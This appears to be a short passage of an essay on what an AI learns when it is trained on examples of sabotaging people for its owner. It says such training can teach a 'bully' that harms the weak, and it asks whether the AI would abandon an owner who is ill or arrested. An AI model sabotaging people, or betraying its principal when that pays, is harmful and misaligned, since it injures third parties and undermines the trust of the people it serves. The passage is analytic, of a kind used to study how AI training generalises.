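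It is especially easy to train a bully by mistake, because successful sabotage usually hurts people who can't prevent it. If every target in the examples is weaker than the owner, the examples fit "harm the weak" as well as they fit "serve the owner". Including attacks on powerful rivals would help to separate the two. So would including cases in which the AI leaves a helpless outsider alone because ruining him would bring the owner nothing, though an owner who wants sabotage may not think to include examples of restraint.

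A plotter would also need examples in which he is ill, bankrupt or under arrest, and in which the AI could gain a lot by abandoning him. Without them, he can't find out whether the AI is loyal to him or only to the stronger side. Genuine records of his affairs will contain few such examples, because he trains the AI while he is rich, healthy and in command.
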